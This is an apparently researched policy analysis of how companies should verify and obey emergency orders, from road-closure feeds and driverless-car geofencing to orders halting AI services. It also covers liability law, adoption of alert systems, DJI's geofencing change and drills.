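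If the order concerns the street, the taxi company should obey immediately and call the dispatch centre afterwards to check it. Checking first would be better only if more than about 43 per cent of orders were false, counting the delay only for genuine orders. This is a reasonable defence of California's decision to accept ordinary messages with a two-minute deadline.

The defence is weaker for large areas, and the statute sets no maximum size. If a false order to avoid an entire city would do $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $10,000, and a three-minute check that costs $1,500 is well worth making, but the company would miss its two-minute deadline. The state could allow more time for very large areas, or require a second official to approve the message before it is sent.

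For the AI service, checking an order is worthwhile if more than one order in 500 is false. Nobody knows the actual rate. FEMA counts more than 70,000 phone alerts in the ten years to 2022. If one in 100 had been false, there would have been at least 700 false alerts, which seems implausibly high. If only one order in 1,000 is false, the expected harm falls to $500,000 and the check is no longer worthwhile. But impostors would probably fake an order to halt a famous AI service more often than they fake a flood warning.

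The harm per minute matters just as much. If the service were helping to spread a cyberattack that cost $1 million a minute, a ten-minute check would cost $10 million. The provider should halt the service before checking the order, even if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the order is false.

The provider can often do better than either choice by imposing a narrow limit immediately and checking the order before halting the rest. Suppose disabling one function prevents 90 per cent of the harm during the ten minutes and costs $200,000 if the order is false.

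| Response | Expected cost if 1 order in 100 is false | If 1 in 1,000 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Halt everything at once | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Check, then halt | $1 million | $1 million |
| Limit one function at once, check, then halt the rest | $102,000 | $100,200 |

The third response has the lowest figure in both columns, so the provider can choose it without knowing how common false orders are. This result depends on the limit preventing most of the harm. If the limit prevented none, the figure for the third response would be slightly higher than the figure for checking first.

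The formula also holds only if the check catches every false order. A call to the dispatch centre would expose an impostor but might not expose a mistaken chief, because it can confirm only what the dispatcher believes. If a check catches only half of all false orders, its benefit is halved. In the AI example, the benefit would then be $2.5 million, which is still more than the $1 million cost of the delay.

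Faster software can leave time for checks. Genasys told ABC News that its system had cut the time to issue evacuation alerts in Los Angeles County from 40–60 minutes to six. The company has a commercial interest in the figure, but if it is roughly right, adding a two-minute second approval would still keep the total to about eight minutes.

### What an order to an AI provider would need

An order to halt a widely used AI service should therefore carry much stronger proof that it is real than a text message about a street does. The table lists what the order and the arrangements around it would need, with a reason for each drawn from past alerts and data requests.

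| Requirement | What the provider would check | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Named office | The signature matches a key registered in advance, and the office may give this kind of order | Criminals sent data requests from real government accounts |
| Scope | The order states which models, functions, users or regions it covers | A missing polygon turned a local warning into a county-wide one |
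| Start and expiry | Both times are present and the order is current | Phones in Los Angeles received alerts that were no longer active |
| Unique number | The provider hasn't already carried out this order | Missing identifiers contributed to duplicate alerts |
| Second approval for wide orders | Two officials have signed separately | One person could send Hawaii's missile alert |
| Call-back route | An official confirms the order on a number exchanged in advance | A reply to a hijacked account may reach the criminal |
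| Log | Both sides record each message, decision and effect | Genasys and the county could not reproduce the failure |

Scope would be the hardest of these to get right, because most of what an AI agent does can't be specified by location. The office and the provider should therefore agree beforehand on how orders will describe it. If an order states no scope, the provider should reject it and call the office, never apply it to everyone. Before acting on any wide order, the provider should tell the office how many users it would affect.

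The second official should look at different evidence from the first, because a second signature adds little but delay if both rely on the same mistaken report. Each official should also have a personal key, because the provider can't tell from a single agency certificate that two people approved the order.

A call-back works only if someone answers. San Francisco's dispatchers once spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, and a provider calling a government office at 3 a.m. could wait as long. The two sides need a rule for that case. For example, the provider could keep a narrow limit in place for a fixed time, call a second office, and extend the limit to a halt of the whole service only when someone confirms the order.

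The office that issues an order also needs the power to cancel it, and should know before an emergency that it has that power. Hawaii's agency lost time because its staff weren't sure they had it. A signed cancellation that gave the order's unique number would let the provider lift the right constraint without affecting any other order still in force.

These procedures need practice. FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* requires each agency to show every month that it can write and send an alert, using a training system separate from the live one. FEMA also numbers its test and live certificates differently, which makes a drill less likely to become a real alert. A drill for an AI provider should include a forged order and a genuine order with the wrong scope, because employees who see only valid orders will soon approve them without checking.

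## Who is liable when an order or a failure to obey does harm

The rule for when to check an order before obeying it includes everyone's losses, but a company has a financial reason to consider only the losses it expects liability law to make it pay for. In the street example, checking prevented $20 of expected harm and cost $1,500 in delay. If courts made the company pay for obeying false orders but not for delaying genuine ones, it would save $20 by checking and the public would bear the $1,500.

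Most lawsuits over such harm rely on negligence. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her harm. Under strict liability, which American courts apply mainly to sellers of defective products, she doesn't have to prove carelessness.

### The authority that sends a wrong or late order

Suppose the fire chief closes the canyon road an hour late and a driver dies there. The driver's family might sue the town, but American governments are immune from lawsuits unless they have agreed to allow them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, with an exception for discretionary decisions. Under the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *United States v. Gaubert*, the exception applies if no rule specified exactly what the employee had to do and the choice involved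 a policy judgement, such as weighing safety against cost. The government is then immune even if the employee chose badly. California has a similar immunity for state and local employees, which would probably cover the chief's decision about when to close the road.

A 2016 wildfire in Tennessee shows how hard the exception can be to apply. On the day before Thanksgiving, a small fire was burning on a peak in Great Smoky Mountains National Park, about 5.5 miles south of Gatlinburg. Teenagers had started it with matches, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Am. Reliable Ins. Co., et al. v. United States*. Five days later, winds of up to 87 miles an hour drove the fire into the town. It killed 14 people, injured 191 and damaged or destroyed 2,500 buildings, according to Justia's *Abbott v. United States* (2023), a summary of the first appeal.

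Victims sued the federal government for failing to warn them. A trial judge dismissed these claims, but the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, revived them in 2023. It told the trial court to consider whether certain publications were mandatory directives. If the publications required park officials to warn the public, the officials had no discretion and the exception didn't apply. In a second case about the fire, the U.S. government (2023) argued that decisions about "what, when, and how to warn the public" were open to policy analysis. One of the three appeals judges who heard that case wrote the opinion, and each of the other two dissented from part of it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *American Reliable Ins. Co. v. United States* (2024).

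The same court had less difficulty with a suit over an earlier disaster, the Nashville flood of 2010. The Grand Ole Opry and others alleged that the Army Corps of Engineers had operated a dam negligently and ignored its flood protocols. The court upheld the dismissal under the discretionary exception, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog.

An emergency plan that says officials *must* close the canyon when a fire comes within 2.7 kilometres saves time, but under this law it also gives a victim's lawyer a mandatory rule to cite. Changing *must* to *may* would make the town safer in court but probably slow its response to a fire.

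### The company that relies on official information

A company that obeys a wrong order may be easier to sue than the official who sent it. The closest precedents involve Jeppesen, a publisher that turned flight procedures from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) into charts for pilots. *Defective Information* (Reutiman, 2012) explains that appeals courts treated the charts as products, which exposed Jeppesen to strict liability.

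In 1981 the Ninth Circuit treated a Jeppesen chart as a defective product after a Bonanza Airlines plane crashed approaching Las Vegas, killing everyone on board. The chart's words and figures were correct, but the drawing conflicted with them. In 1983, after another crash, the Second Circuit also treated a Jeppesen chart as a product. That chart wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at the airport in Martinsburg, West Virginia.

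*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is more relevant to emergency orders because the alleged mistake was the government's. After a crash near Cold Bay, Alaska, a jury found against the chart publisher Jeppesen, according to the opinion by Judge Beezer. Jeppesen argued that it had accurately republished a government procedure, but the Ninth Circuit answered that the company had converted the text into a graphic and presented the chart as complete. Jeppesen's manual required employees to check each procedure's "validity and completeness", so the company could have found the error and asked for a correction, according to *Spatial Products* (2008), a lawyer's summary of the case. Strict liability applied regardless of how careful the company had been.

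A navigation app also converts official data into guidance people follow. If the chief's town closes the safe road by mistake and Waze sends evacuees through the canyon, Waze could have to pay for the town's error under the reasoning in *Brocklesby*, even though the town itself is immune. The Las Vegas case is closer to an error in the conversion, such as an app turning a correct full closure into a hazard warning.

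But Jeppesen had time to research a procedure before it printed a chart. Waze can't investigate every closure in the few minutes before it appears, and making it try would defeat the purpose of the feed. A court could reasonably expect Waze to catch a closure that cuts off a whole town, but not one posted for the wrong canyon.

Courts may also decide that a route isn't a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply strict liability to the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers became seriously ill after eating mushrooms it described as safe. The court said that a chart, unlike the ideas in a book, is like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be too. Reutiman finds the distinction unconvincing because both the guide and the charts described the physical world to people doing something dangerous. But he expects courts to treat GPS directions as a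 service or as information separate from the device, which would keep them outside strict liability.

As of 2025, no American appeals court had directly decided whether consumer software is a product, according to *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2025). Trial courts disagree. In a 2023 case about social media and children, a federal judge examined individual features instead of whole apps and treated some of them as products. Other trial courts have since cited her approach in deciding that Uber and Grindr are products. A court could likewise decide whether an app's routing is a product without deciding whether its restaurant reviews are.

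Strict liability might not make maps much safer. Reutiman argues that a company will pay for a precaution only if it costs less than the accidents it prevents, whether or not victims have to prove negligence. Strict liability mainly helps victims by making their claims cheaper to prove, and it spreads the cost of accidents among customers.

### The company that ignores a warning

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was following Google Maps home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, when he drove off a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013 and drowned in the creek below. A year later, his family sued Google and the people they identified as responsible for the private road.

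The family's strongest evidence is that another resident had used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that Google was directing drivers over the bridge. Google confirmed by email that November that it was reviewing her report, but the suit claims Google did nothing more, according to Schoenbaum. The family's lawyers add that the map still showed the road as passable after Google learned of the death (Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023)). Google expressed sympathy and said it aimed to provide accurate routes. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports of a ruling, trial or settlement.

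Google could first argue that it owed Paxson no duty. According to Enjuris, a legal information website, an earlier court accepted that argument when a pedestrian named Rosenberg sued over walking directions. The court's reason was that Google publishes its information to the general public. The Paxson family can answer that Google had received a specific warning about this bridge and had two years to act on it. It would be sensible to impose a duty in that situation, because a duty to act on clear reports of a deadly error is much narrower than a duty to guarantee every road on the map.

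The family must also prove causation. If Google had removed the bridge from its maps, Paxson would probably have taken another road. But the state highway patrol said the usual barricades were missing because of vandalism (Mahoning Matters), and a barricade would probably have saved him too. An accident can have more than one legal cause, so the missing barricades don't automatically clear Google. Paxson's own driving also matters because North Carolina generally bars a claim if the victim's carelessness contributed at all to the accident. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a teaching note, raises this defence. The family's lawyers say he was driving cautiously in darkness and rain.

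Google warns in its terms of use that real conditions may differ from the map and that people use it at their own risk. It can also argue in its defence that Paxson accepted that risk, but courts don't always enforce such terms, especially after a death. And the terms can't bind someone who never agreed to them, such as a pedestrian hit by a driver who was following the app.

If Waze ignored a closure that the chief reported through her feed, her report would be better evidence of danger than a message from an unknown resident. But Waze would have had minutes to act, while Google had two years. The family of a driver who died ten minutes after the report would have to prove that a reasonable company would have changed the route in time.

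### What the law does for phone carriers

Congress settled most of these questions for mobile carriers in the Warning, Alert, and Response Network (WARN) Act of 2006, which lets them choose whether to transmit emergency alerts. Under the U.S. Code (2008), a carrier that transmits alerts and meets its obligations is not liable to its subscribers or users for harm from sending an alert or failing to send one. The code also says that choosing not to participate, or withdrawing later, is not by itself grounds for a lawsuit.

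The act encouraged carriers to join by removing the risk that one missed alert would bring thousands of lawsuits. It also gave them a reason to maintain their equipment, because they lose the protection if they fail to meet their obligations. The large American carriers all joined, but it is hard to measure how much the immunity contributed, since no carrier would want to be the only one that didn't carry tornado warnings. H.R. 7022, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would similarly protect carriers that choose not to send alerts by satellite.

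The victim gets very little compensation. If an evacuation alert never reaches a woman and she dies when a wildfire burns her house, her family can't recover damages from a carrier that met its obligations. The agency that sent the alert may be immune. If it is, and no one else was at fault, the family has only whatever insurance she carried.

The protection covers only claims by subscribers and users. If a false alert made a driver swerve into a cyclist, the cyclist might be neither. This limit would matter in an AI law modeled on the act, because an AI agent often affects people who have no account with its provider.

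### Driverless fleets and penalties without a price

When a driverless car hurts someone, the victim can sue the company that operates it, with no human driver to share the blame. In California, breaking a safety law creates a presumption of negligence if the violation caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A taxi company that took ten minutes to act on the chief's message would therefore be in a weak position if one of its cars then blocked an ambulance. If it directed its fleet within the two-minute deadline and the car got stuck anyway, the victim would have to prove some other fault.

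Most obstruction causes no injury that anyone can prove, so public penalties matter more than private lawsuits. A California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for priority because the car's driving posed a clear danger of injury.

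The notice carries no set penalty, and it isn't clear what the DMV will do with it, according to the California State Assembly. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy and have no obvious way to check that the notice arrived, so the state is relying on the company to report its own offence.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, doubts that a conventional ticket would help much. A fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", he told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*. He sees some merit in keeping count of violations if that leads to consequences, which the DMV can impose by restricting the company's fleet. A month without airport trips would cost a taxi company far more than a pile of tickets. But the DMV needs complete records to justify a restriction, so it should start by having the police send it their notices directly.

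San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan has proposed charging companies a "cost recovery fee" when their driverless cars cause a false emergency report or impede an emergency response. The city attorney was still drafting the measure in July, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect later in 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The headline calls the charge a fine, but a fee that only recovers costs would probably be small. The fire department had 31 internal reports of incidents involving driverless vehicles, so at an assumed $1,000 each, the companies would have paid $31,000 in total. The fee would reimburse the city for a fire crew's wasted time, but it would not compensate a family whose house burned during the delay.

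### A mistaken order to halt AI agents

Suppose a federal office orders an AI provider to cut its agents off from outside websites because it believes attackers are using the agents. The office has misread a log, and the attack came from another company's model. Overnight, a hospital's agent stops ordering blood from a regional supplier, and an online shop's agent stops confirming sales. The hospital postpones an operation, and the patient suffers a lasting injury.

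The patient would have difficulty suing the office, because deciding whether to halt a service in a suspected attack looks like a policy judgement that the discretionary exception protects. The claim would be stronger if a binding rule required two officials to approve the order and only one had done so. Making such safeguards mandatory rather than advisory could also help victims overcome the government's immunity.

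A provider that obeyed an order can argue that it had no choice. This is persuasive if it did exactly what a valid order required, but less so if it halted more than that. When Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't sort users by nationality, the design of its systems extended the order to people the order didn't name. *Brocklesby* suggests that the argument is also weaker if the provider could have detected the mistake, for example because its own logs plainly showed no attack.

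The hospital might be both a victim and a defendant. Its patient could argue that a hospital should never depend on an agent for blood without having a phone number as a backup and a person to call it. That may be the patient's best claim, since hospitals clearly owe their patients a duty of care, while an AI provider's duty to someone else's patient is uncertain. Courts have begun to let claims against AI companies proceed. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of a suit against the company behind Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling didn't establish that the company was liable.

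The online shop is in a weaker position because it has lost only money. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, because one accident can cause an almost unlimited number of them. After a cargo ship destroyed Baltimore's Key Bridge, a federal judge threw out most of the economic claims against the ship's owner and manager (Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). As with the bridge, thousands of businesses may depend on an AI service without owning any part of it. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the provider, which may offer little more than a refund for the hours the service was down.

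If the attack is real and the provider spends an hour verifying the order, a bank that loses money in the attack would have to prove that a reasonable provider would have acted sooner. Ten minutes for a call-back seems easy to defend for a service with millions of users, but an hour on hold does not, particularly if the provider could have disabled one function in the meantime. The bank could recover only for harm that the delay caused, so it would recover nothing for money the attackers took before the order arrived.

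### Immunity, compensation or fines

The table compares liability rules using the street and AI examples from the discussion of checks. It shows what a company would do under each rule if it cared only about its own costs.

| What the company has to pay for | Order to clear a street | Order to halt an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying false orders | Checks first | Checks first |
| Delaying genuine orders | Obeys at once | Obeys at once |
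| Both | Obeys at once | Checks first |
| Neither | No financial reason to do either | No financial reason to do either |
| *Best for the public* | *Obeys at once* | *Checks first* |

Only a company that pays for both kinds of harm makes the right choice in both cases. Real companies also care about their reputations, and courts can't measure harm this precisely, but the table shows what each rule encourages.

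Immunity for good-faith compliance would protect a company from liability for harm caused by obeying a false order. The best argument for it is speed, because a company that can't be sued for obeying doesn't need to consult its lawyers first. The strongest objection is that an innocent victim may have nobody left to sue, because the official is often immune too. Immunity also removes a reason to question an order that is obviously wrong.

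Existing law grants such immunity only in particular areas. The WARN Act protects carriers. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with orders under it. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law could shield a military contractor from liability for a helicopter's design. The contractor must have followed reasonably precise specifications that the government approved, and must have warned the government of dangers it knew about. A general immunity for obeying orders to halt AI agents would be new. It should include a similar duty to warn, so that a provider that knows a hospital depends on the service must tell the office to qualify for protection.

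State compensation would pay the patient, and perhaps the shop, without requiring either to prove negligence. The best argument for it is that the public benefits from quick orders, so it is fair for the public to pay for the mistaken ones. The strongest objection is the expense. A mistaken halt of a service used by millions could produce claims of hundreds of millions of dollars, and an official who feared the bill might wait too long to act. Courts have traditionally let officials destroy a house to stop a fire without paying its owner, so compensation for a mistaken halt would probably require a new statute. One possible model is the US fund for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a small tax on each dose. A fund for AI could start with physical injuries and cap payments for lost business.

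Fines for delay don't require a victim to prove causation, which is a major advantage when the harm is spread among thousands of people. The best argument against them is that they push a company to obey an order before checking it, which is the wrong choice for the AI service in the table. California's DMV can already restrict a driverless fleet, but fines for delay in halting AI agents are still a proposal. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose them by the day, which would work better against a company that refuses to comply than against one that is twenty minutes late.

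Combining these rules would avoid the worst effects of each. The law could give the provider a fixed time to verify a wide order, say ten minutes, and fine it for each minute after that. It could protect a provider that made the agreed checks and stayed within the order's scope, and the public fund could pay people injured by a mistaken order. The office that sent the order should contribute enough from its own budget to give it a reason to avoid mistakes, but not so much that it is afraid to send orders.

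## Why agencies and companies join these systems or stay out

Closure feeds to navigation apps are mostly voluntary in the United States, so a closure usually reaches an app only if the agency and the company have both already decided that joining is worthwhile. The National Academies' *Use of Waze for Cities Partnership Data for Operations and Planning* (2025) reports that one state agency can't join Waze's programme for public authorities because the state's liability statutes conflict with the agreement, which Waze no longer amends.

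### How many agencies have joined

Waze for Cities began in October 2014 with 10 cities. By December 2018 it had more than 800 partners, according to Route Fifty's *How Waze partners with cities on data sharing*. An undated Waze leaflet puts the number at nearly 1,000, and the National Academies put it above 3,000 worldwide.

Even if all 3,000 partners were American local governments, they would be about one in 13 of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships. This understates coverage because one state partner can report closures in hundreds of towns, though some partners are universities, which have few roads to close.

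Sources disagree on how many authorities belong to IPAWS, the federal gateway for emergency alerts. FEMA reported more than 1,800 on its website in April 2024, but on another page in September 2025 it reported more than 1,600, with over 100 others applying. Eddie Bertola, a consultant who trains officials to send alerts, told Communications Daily (2025) that there were close to 2,000. Some members may have dropped out, or FEMA may not have updated one of the pages.

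In June, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that about a third of US counties couldn't send alerts through IPAWS. Its September update, *The Emergency Alert System* (2025), says only "several counties" and doesn't explain the change, so the earlier figure warrants some caution.

| System | Latest count | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Waze for Cities | More than 3,000 partners worldwide (2025) | About 39,000 local governments in the US alone |
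| Esri's closure sharing | More than 100 communities in several countries (July 2026) | The same 39,000 |
| IPAWS | More than 1,600 authorities (September 2025) | 70% of Americans had a local authority with access (2020) |
| Roadworks feeds (WZDx) | 40 active feeds (June 2026) | 10 feeds added or updated since July 2025 |

The U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026) gives the count of roadworks feeds. This count is probably the best measure of the four, because the centre continuously checks the feeds for errors and the registry drops any that stay offline. The counts for the other three systems cover all members, including any that have sent nothing recently.

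### Members that don't send

State and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama did not interrupt radio and television programmes with a warning before Hurricane Katrina reached land in 2005, although they could have, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also says that some officials avoid broadcast alerts for fear of causing panic.

Joining IPAWS takes little training. Sutton (2025) told Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* that one employee has to complete a two-hour online course and one has to send a test message. But membership may be of little use to a town if its trained employee is asleep during a fire.

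Sutton, who studies warning messages, also reported that only 8.5 per cent of phone alerts from 2012 to 2022 contained all five elements that research recommends: the source, the hazard, the place, the time and what to do. This is partly because alerts were limited to 90 characters until 2019, which made it hard to include all five. The limit is now 360, but Sutton says agencies still send many alerts at the old length. In 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that state and local authorities had sent most of their phone alerts in English only, although they are allowed to translate them.

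There seems to be no similar measure for road closures, such as the share that reach Waze within ten minutes of a police officer blocking the road. A state could calculate this from records it already has by matching its police dispatch logs to the times in its feed. Researchers in Tennessee have compared Waze's crash reports with the state's own, and the same method would work for closures.

### What each side gains

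Waze gives agencies free traffic data and asks them to report road closures in return. Lake County, Illinois, joined because its Bluetooth road sensors were too slow, covered too few roads and cost too much to maintain. It now records travel times from Waze on more than 600 stretches of road and sends Waze its incidents and roadworks. Waze's data can be much richer than an agency's own. In a three-week evaluation in Virginia in 2017, Waze reported about 20 times as many incidents as the state's system on the same roads, though some of those would have been minor crashes that the state doesn't record.

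Waze can give better routes when agencies tell it about road closures that its drivers might take longer to report. The company told Route Fifty that it alerted 320,000 users to closures during the Pope's visit to Philadelphia in 2015, and that the city reported 20 per cent less congestion than during another big event a year earlier. But the events differed, and many people may have stayed home to avoid the crowds.

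This exchange gives agencies a good reason to join but little reason to report closures quickly. Louisville, Kentucky, uses Waze's data to check whether new traffic signal timings have reduced jams. A city that joined for that purpose gets the same benefit whether it reports a closure in five minutes or the next morning. Waze could encourage faster reporting by showing each partner how long its closure reports took to arrive, next to the figures for similar agencies.

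Government grants have also helped. In January 2021 the U.S. Department of Transportation gave $2.37 million to 13 roadworks data projects in 13 states, or about $182,000 each. The programme was one-time, and some of those states might have built data feeds without it.

### What keeps agencies out

Sending an alert through IPAWS is free, but an agency has to buy the software from an approved supplier, at a price that depends partly on the number of users and the population. According to the Congressional Research Service, small jurisdictions may be unable to afford the software and staff, and those that start with a grant may struggle to keep paying when it ends. A county without access can ask the state to send its alert, but this takes another telephone call and adds to the delay.

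Grants can also stop without warning. In January 2025 the federal government froze a $40 million programme to modernize public broadcasters' alert equipment, and FEMA did not release the money until April. In July Congress withdrew funding from the organization that was distributing the grants.

Agencies face obstacles besides money. In 2020 GAO recommended that FEMA set up procedures to deal with pending applications, so some agencies that wanted to join were evidently waiting. GAO also suggested that alerting authorities might trust and use the system more if they had better information about how well phone alerts performed. Bertola, who sells training, considers the shortage of training and expertise a far bigger challenge than federal budget cuts.

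Closure feeds also take technical skill and staff time. Many of Waze's partners lack the technical ability to build a feed, so the company offers web tools, but someone still has to use them when the road closes. The evacuation orders for west Altadena, for example, went out at 3:25 a.m., when a small town's road department would normally be empty. Until July 2026, towns that used Esri's closure form had to report to Waze separately, and Esri says many contributors asked for this to change.

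Legal terms deter some agencies that could manage the technical work. Besides the state with the liability problem, the National Academies describe an agency that needed changes to the agreement because of restrictions on accepting free data. Many other agencies have had trouble with Waze's request for credit when they republish its data. These obstacles are minor, but public lawyers have little to gain by approving an unusual contract.

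Some agencies that joined are dissatisfied. At a federal meeting in 2019, state agencies asked for a way to propose evacuation routes to Waze and for more detail on partial closures. They pointed out that Waze's routes often differ from the detours they recommend. Many also found it harder to get Waze's attention as the number of partners grew, which could discourage agencies from reporting problems.

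### DJI stops enforcing its no-fly zones

Companies can also leave. The Chinese company DJI, which by one estimate has 90 per cent of the world's consumer drone market, voluntarily introduced geofencing in 2013. Its drones would not take off inside a restricted zone, such as an airport or a prison. A drone that reached the edge of a zone slowed down and hovered, and one that got inside landed automatically, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. In certain areas, DJI also enforced temporary flight restrictions, which the FAA uses to keep aircraft away from emergencies such as wildfires, so an official notice could stop a privately owned drone.

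On 9 January 2025, during the Palisades fire, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage. He flew it at least 2.5 kilometres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane from Quebec with two crew members aboard, and left a hole about three by six inches in the left wing. After the plane landed, mechanics found the damage and took the plane out of service. The repairs cost at least $65,169, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). Akemann pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention and ordered him to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines (ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025)).

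Four days after the collision, DJI turned its American no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots who install the update see an alert but can keep flying.

The change can't have caused the collision, because DJI was still enforcing its zones when it happened. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, suggests that geofencing may have been irrelevant, because the plane seems to have stayed outside the restricted areas that day. The Justice Department says the FAA had prohibited drones near the fires but doesn't say exactly where the collision happened. Hunterbrook Media quotes another explanation, that a drone needs an internet connection before take-off to receive new restrictions. If so, DJI's system was least reliable for restrictions issued in the past few hours, which matter most in a fire.

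DJI (2025) justified the change on the principle that the pilot bears final responsibility for a flight. In a second post, DJI pointed out that regulators had had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and had chosen other measures, such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. The company also gave the practical reasons that pilots with instant FAA approval, including those from public safety agencies on lifesaving work, still had to wait for DJI's staff to unlock the drone, and that DJI's zones around airports didn't always match the FAA's.

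Some people suspected retaliation because the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any political motive and said it had planned the American update months earlier. It had begun making the same change in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024, which supports its account.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the company's decision to stop using geofencing to block US flights. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules (Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*). DJI replied that Europe had seen no evidence of increased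 risk, but its claim covered only a year. Neither he nor DJI gave figures for these claims.

DJI considers Remote ID an adequate replacement for blocking flights over airports, according to Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports*. Remote ID may help the police find a reckless pilot, but it can't keep the drone out of a plane's path. DJI's complaint about slow unlocking was reasonable, but the company could have fixed the problem by unlocking a drone automatically whenever the FAA approved a flight.

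DJI (2025) says it began extending the change to its remaining markets in November 2025. In the United States, pilots must still obey FAA restrictions, and interfering with firefighting is illegal even where no restriction is in force. But the FAA told Hunterbrook Media in January 2025 that it doesn't require manufacturers to provide geofencing. The FCC banned new sales of foreign-made drones in December 2025, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*, but the ban doesn't restore the old zones on drones people already own.

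In May 2026 the FAA proposed letting critical sites in 16 sectors, such as energy and water treatment, apply online for drone restrictions (FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule* (2026)). Private sites now need a government sponsor, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). The proposal would create more places where drones may not fly, but compliance would still depend on pilots unless drones also enforced the restrictions.

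### What drills test

An agency that misses one of FEMA's monthly practice alerts gets a reminder. After two misses in a row, FEMA also tells the state, and after three, the agency loses access to the live system until it completes a practice alert successfully. This gives agencies a strong reason to practice, but the penalty falls partly on residents, who would have to rely on someone else to warn them.

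The test is also very easy. FEMA prescribes the text, which begins "TEST TEST TEST", and doesn't evaluate whether the sender has outlined an area on the map, so an agency could pass every month without practising the step that failed in Los Angeles County's false alert. Sutton told Congress that the exercise tests the software, not the sender's ability to write a warning. FEMA admits in its *IPAWS Monthly Proficiency Demonstration Scenarios* that the requirement can become "routine and boring", and offers short invented emergencies to make it more useful. FEMA should make at least some of these scenarios compulsory and check the map as well as the message.

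Better training seems to help. Sutton's team taught more than 500 emergency managers to write alerts with software that prompts them for each element, and the managers scored significantly higher on tests after the training than before. Her team designed both the software and the course, and the tests measured knowledge and skills, not alerts sent in later emergencies. The training stopped in May 2025 when its FEMA contract ended.

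Federal law also requires a nationwide test of the broadcast alert system at least every three years. In 2021, FEMA sent the test from station to station, and 89.3 per cent of participants received it. In 2023, FEMA used IPAWS, and 93.6 per cent passed the test on. These figures don't show that practice improved the system, because the tests used different routes and the figures measure different things. The 2023 test did reveal a fault that FEMA and the FCC could act on. About 23 per cent of participants had outdated software or equipment too old to update, and stations with outdated software performed worst.

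The latest nationwide test took place on 17 November 2026. FEMA had announced it in September (Skinner, 2026, *FEMA conducts nationwide emergency alert test*), so stations had plenty of time to prepare. Many Americans missed the test because it covered radio and television but not phones (Griffiths, 2026, *Didn't Get Tuesday's FEMA Emergency Alert Test?*).

Agencies can also hold drills with navigation companies. In spring 2022, North Carolina's transport department rehearsed a hurricane response with Waze. The department sent road closures and an evacuation zone, and Waze drew the zone for its map. The National Academies say that staff became more familiar with Waze's tools and its crisis team, but give no times for any step.

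It isn't clear whether any city has rehearsed clearing a driverless fleet from an area, since a city and a company could hold a rehearsal without announcing it. San Francisco's Fleet Week zone could show whether cars stay out of an area, but not how quickly they leave one.

### Which conditions went with real use

Mutual benefit has the strongest record for recruiting members. Waze's programme grew from 10 partners to more than 3,000 without a general legal duty to join. The evidence that mutual benefit produces prompt closures is much weaker, because the agency gets its traffic data whether or not closures are prompt. DJI's case suggests that a company may leave when its customers complain about a safety feature that no regulator requires.

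A shared format removes repeated work, and the requests to Esri show that agencies want one. It is harder to prove that a shared format leads to more use. Local authorities sent 182 per cent more public alerts in 2020 than in 2019, more likely because of the pandemic than because of the single format, which IPAWS had already used for years. Forty roadworks feeds in a common format are better evidence, though grants and federal technical help contributed.

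A legal duty reliably gets agencies and companies to do whatever the law measures. IPAWS members have to send a monthly message, and a message that says "TEST" is enough. California requires driverless car companies to obey emergency geofencing messages, but nobody is known to have sent one, since the law puts no matching duty on cities to prepare. A duty on companies can keep them from leaving the way DJI did, but it doesn't ensure that a fire department has a trained person on the night shift.

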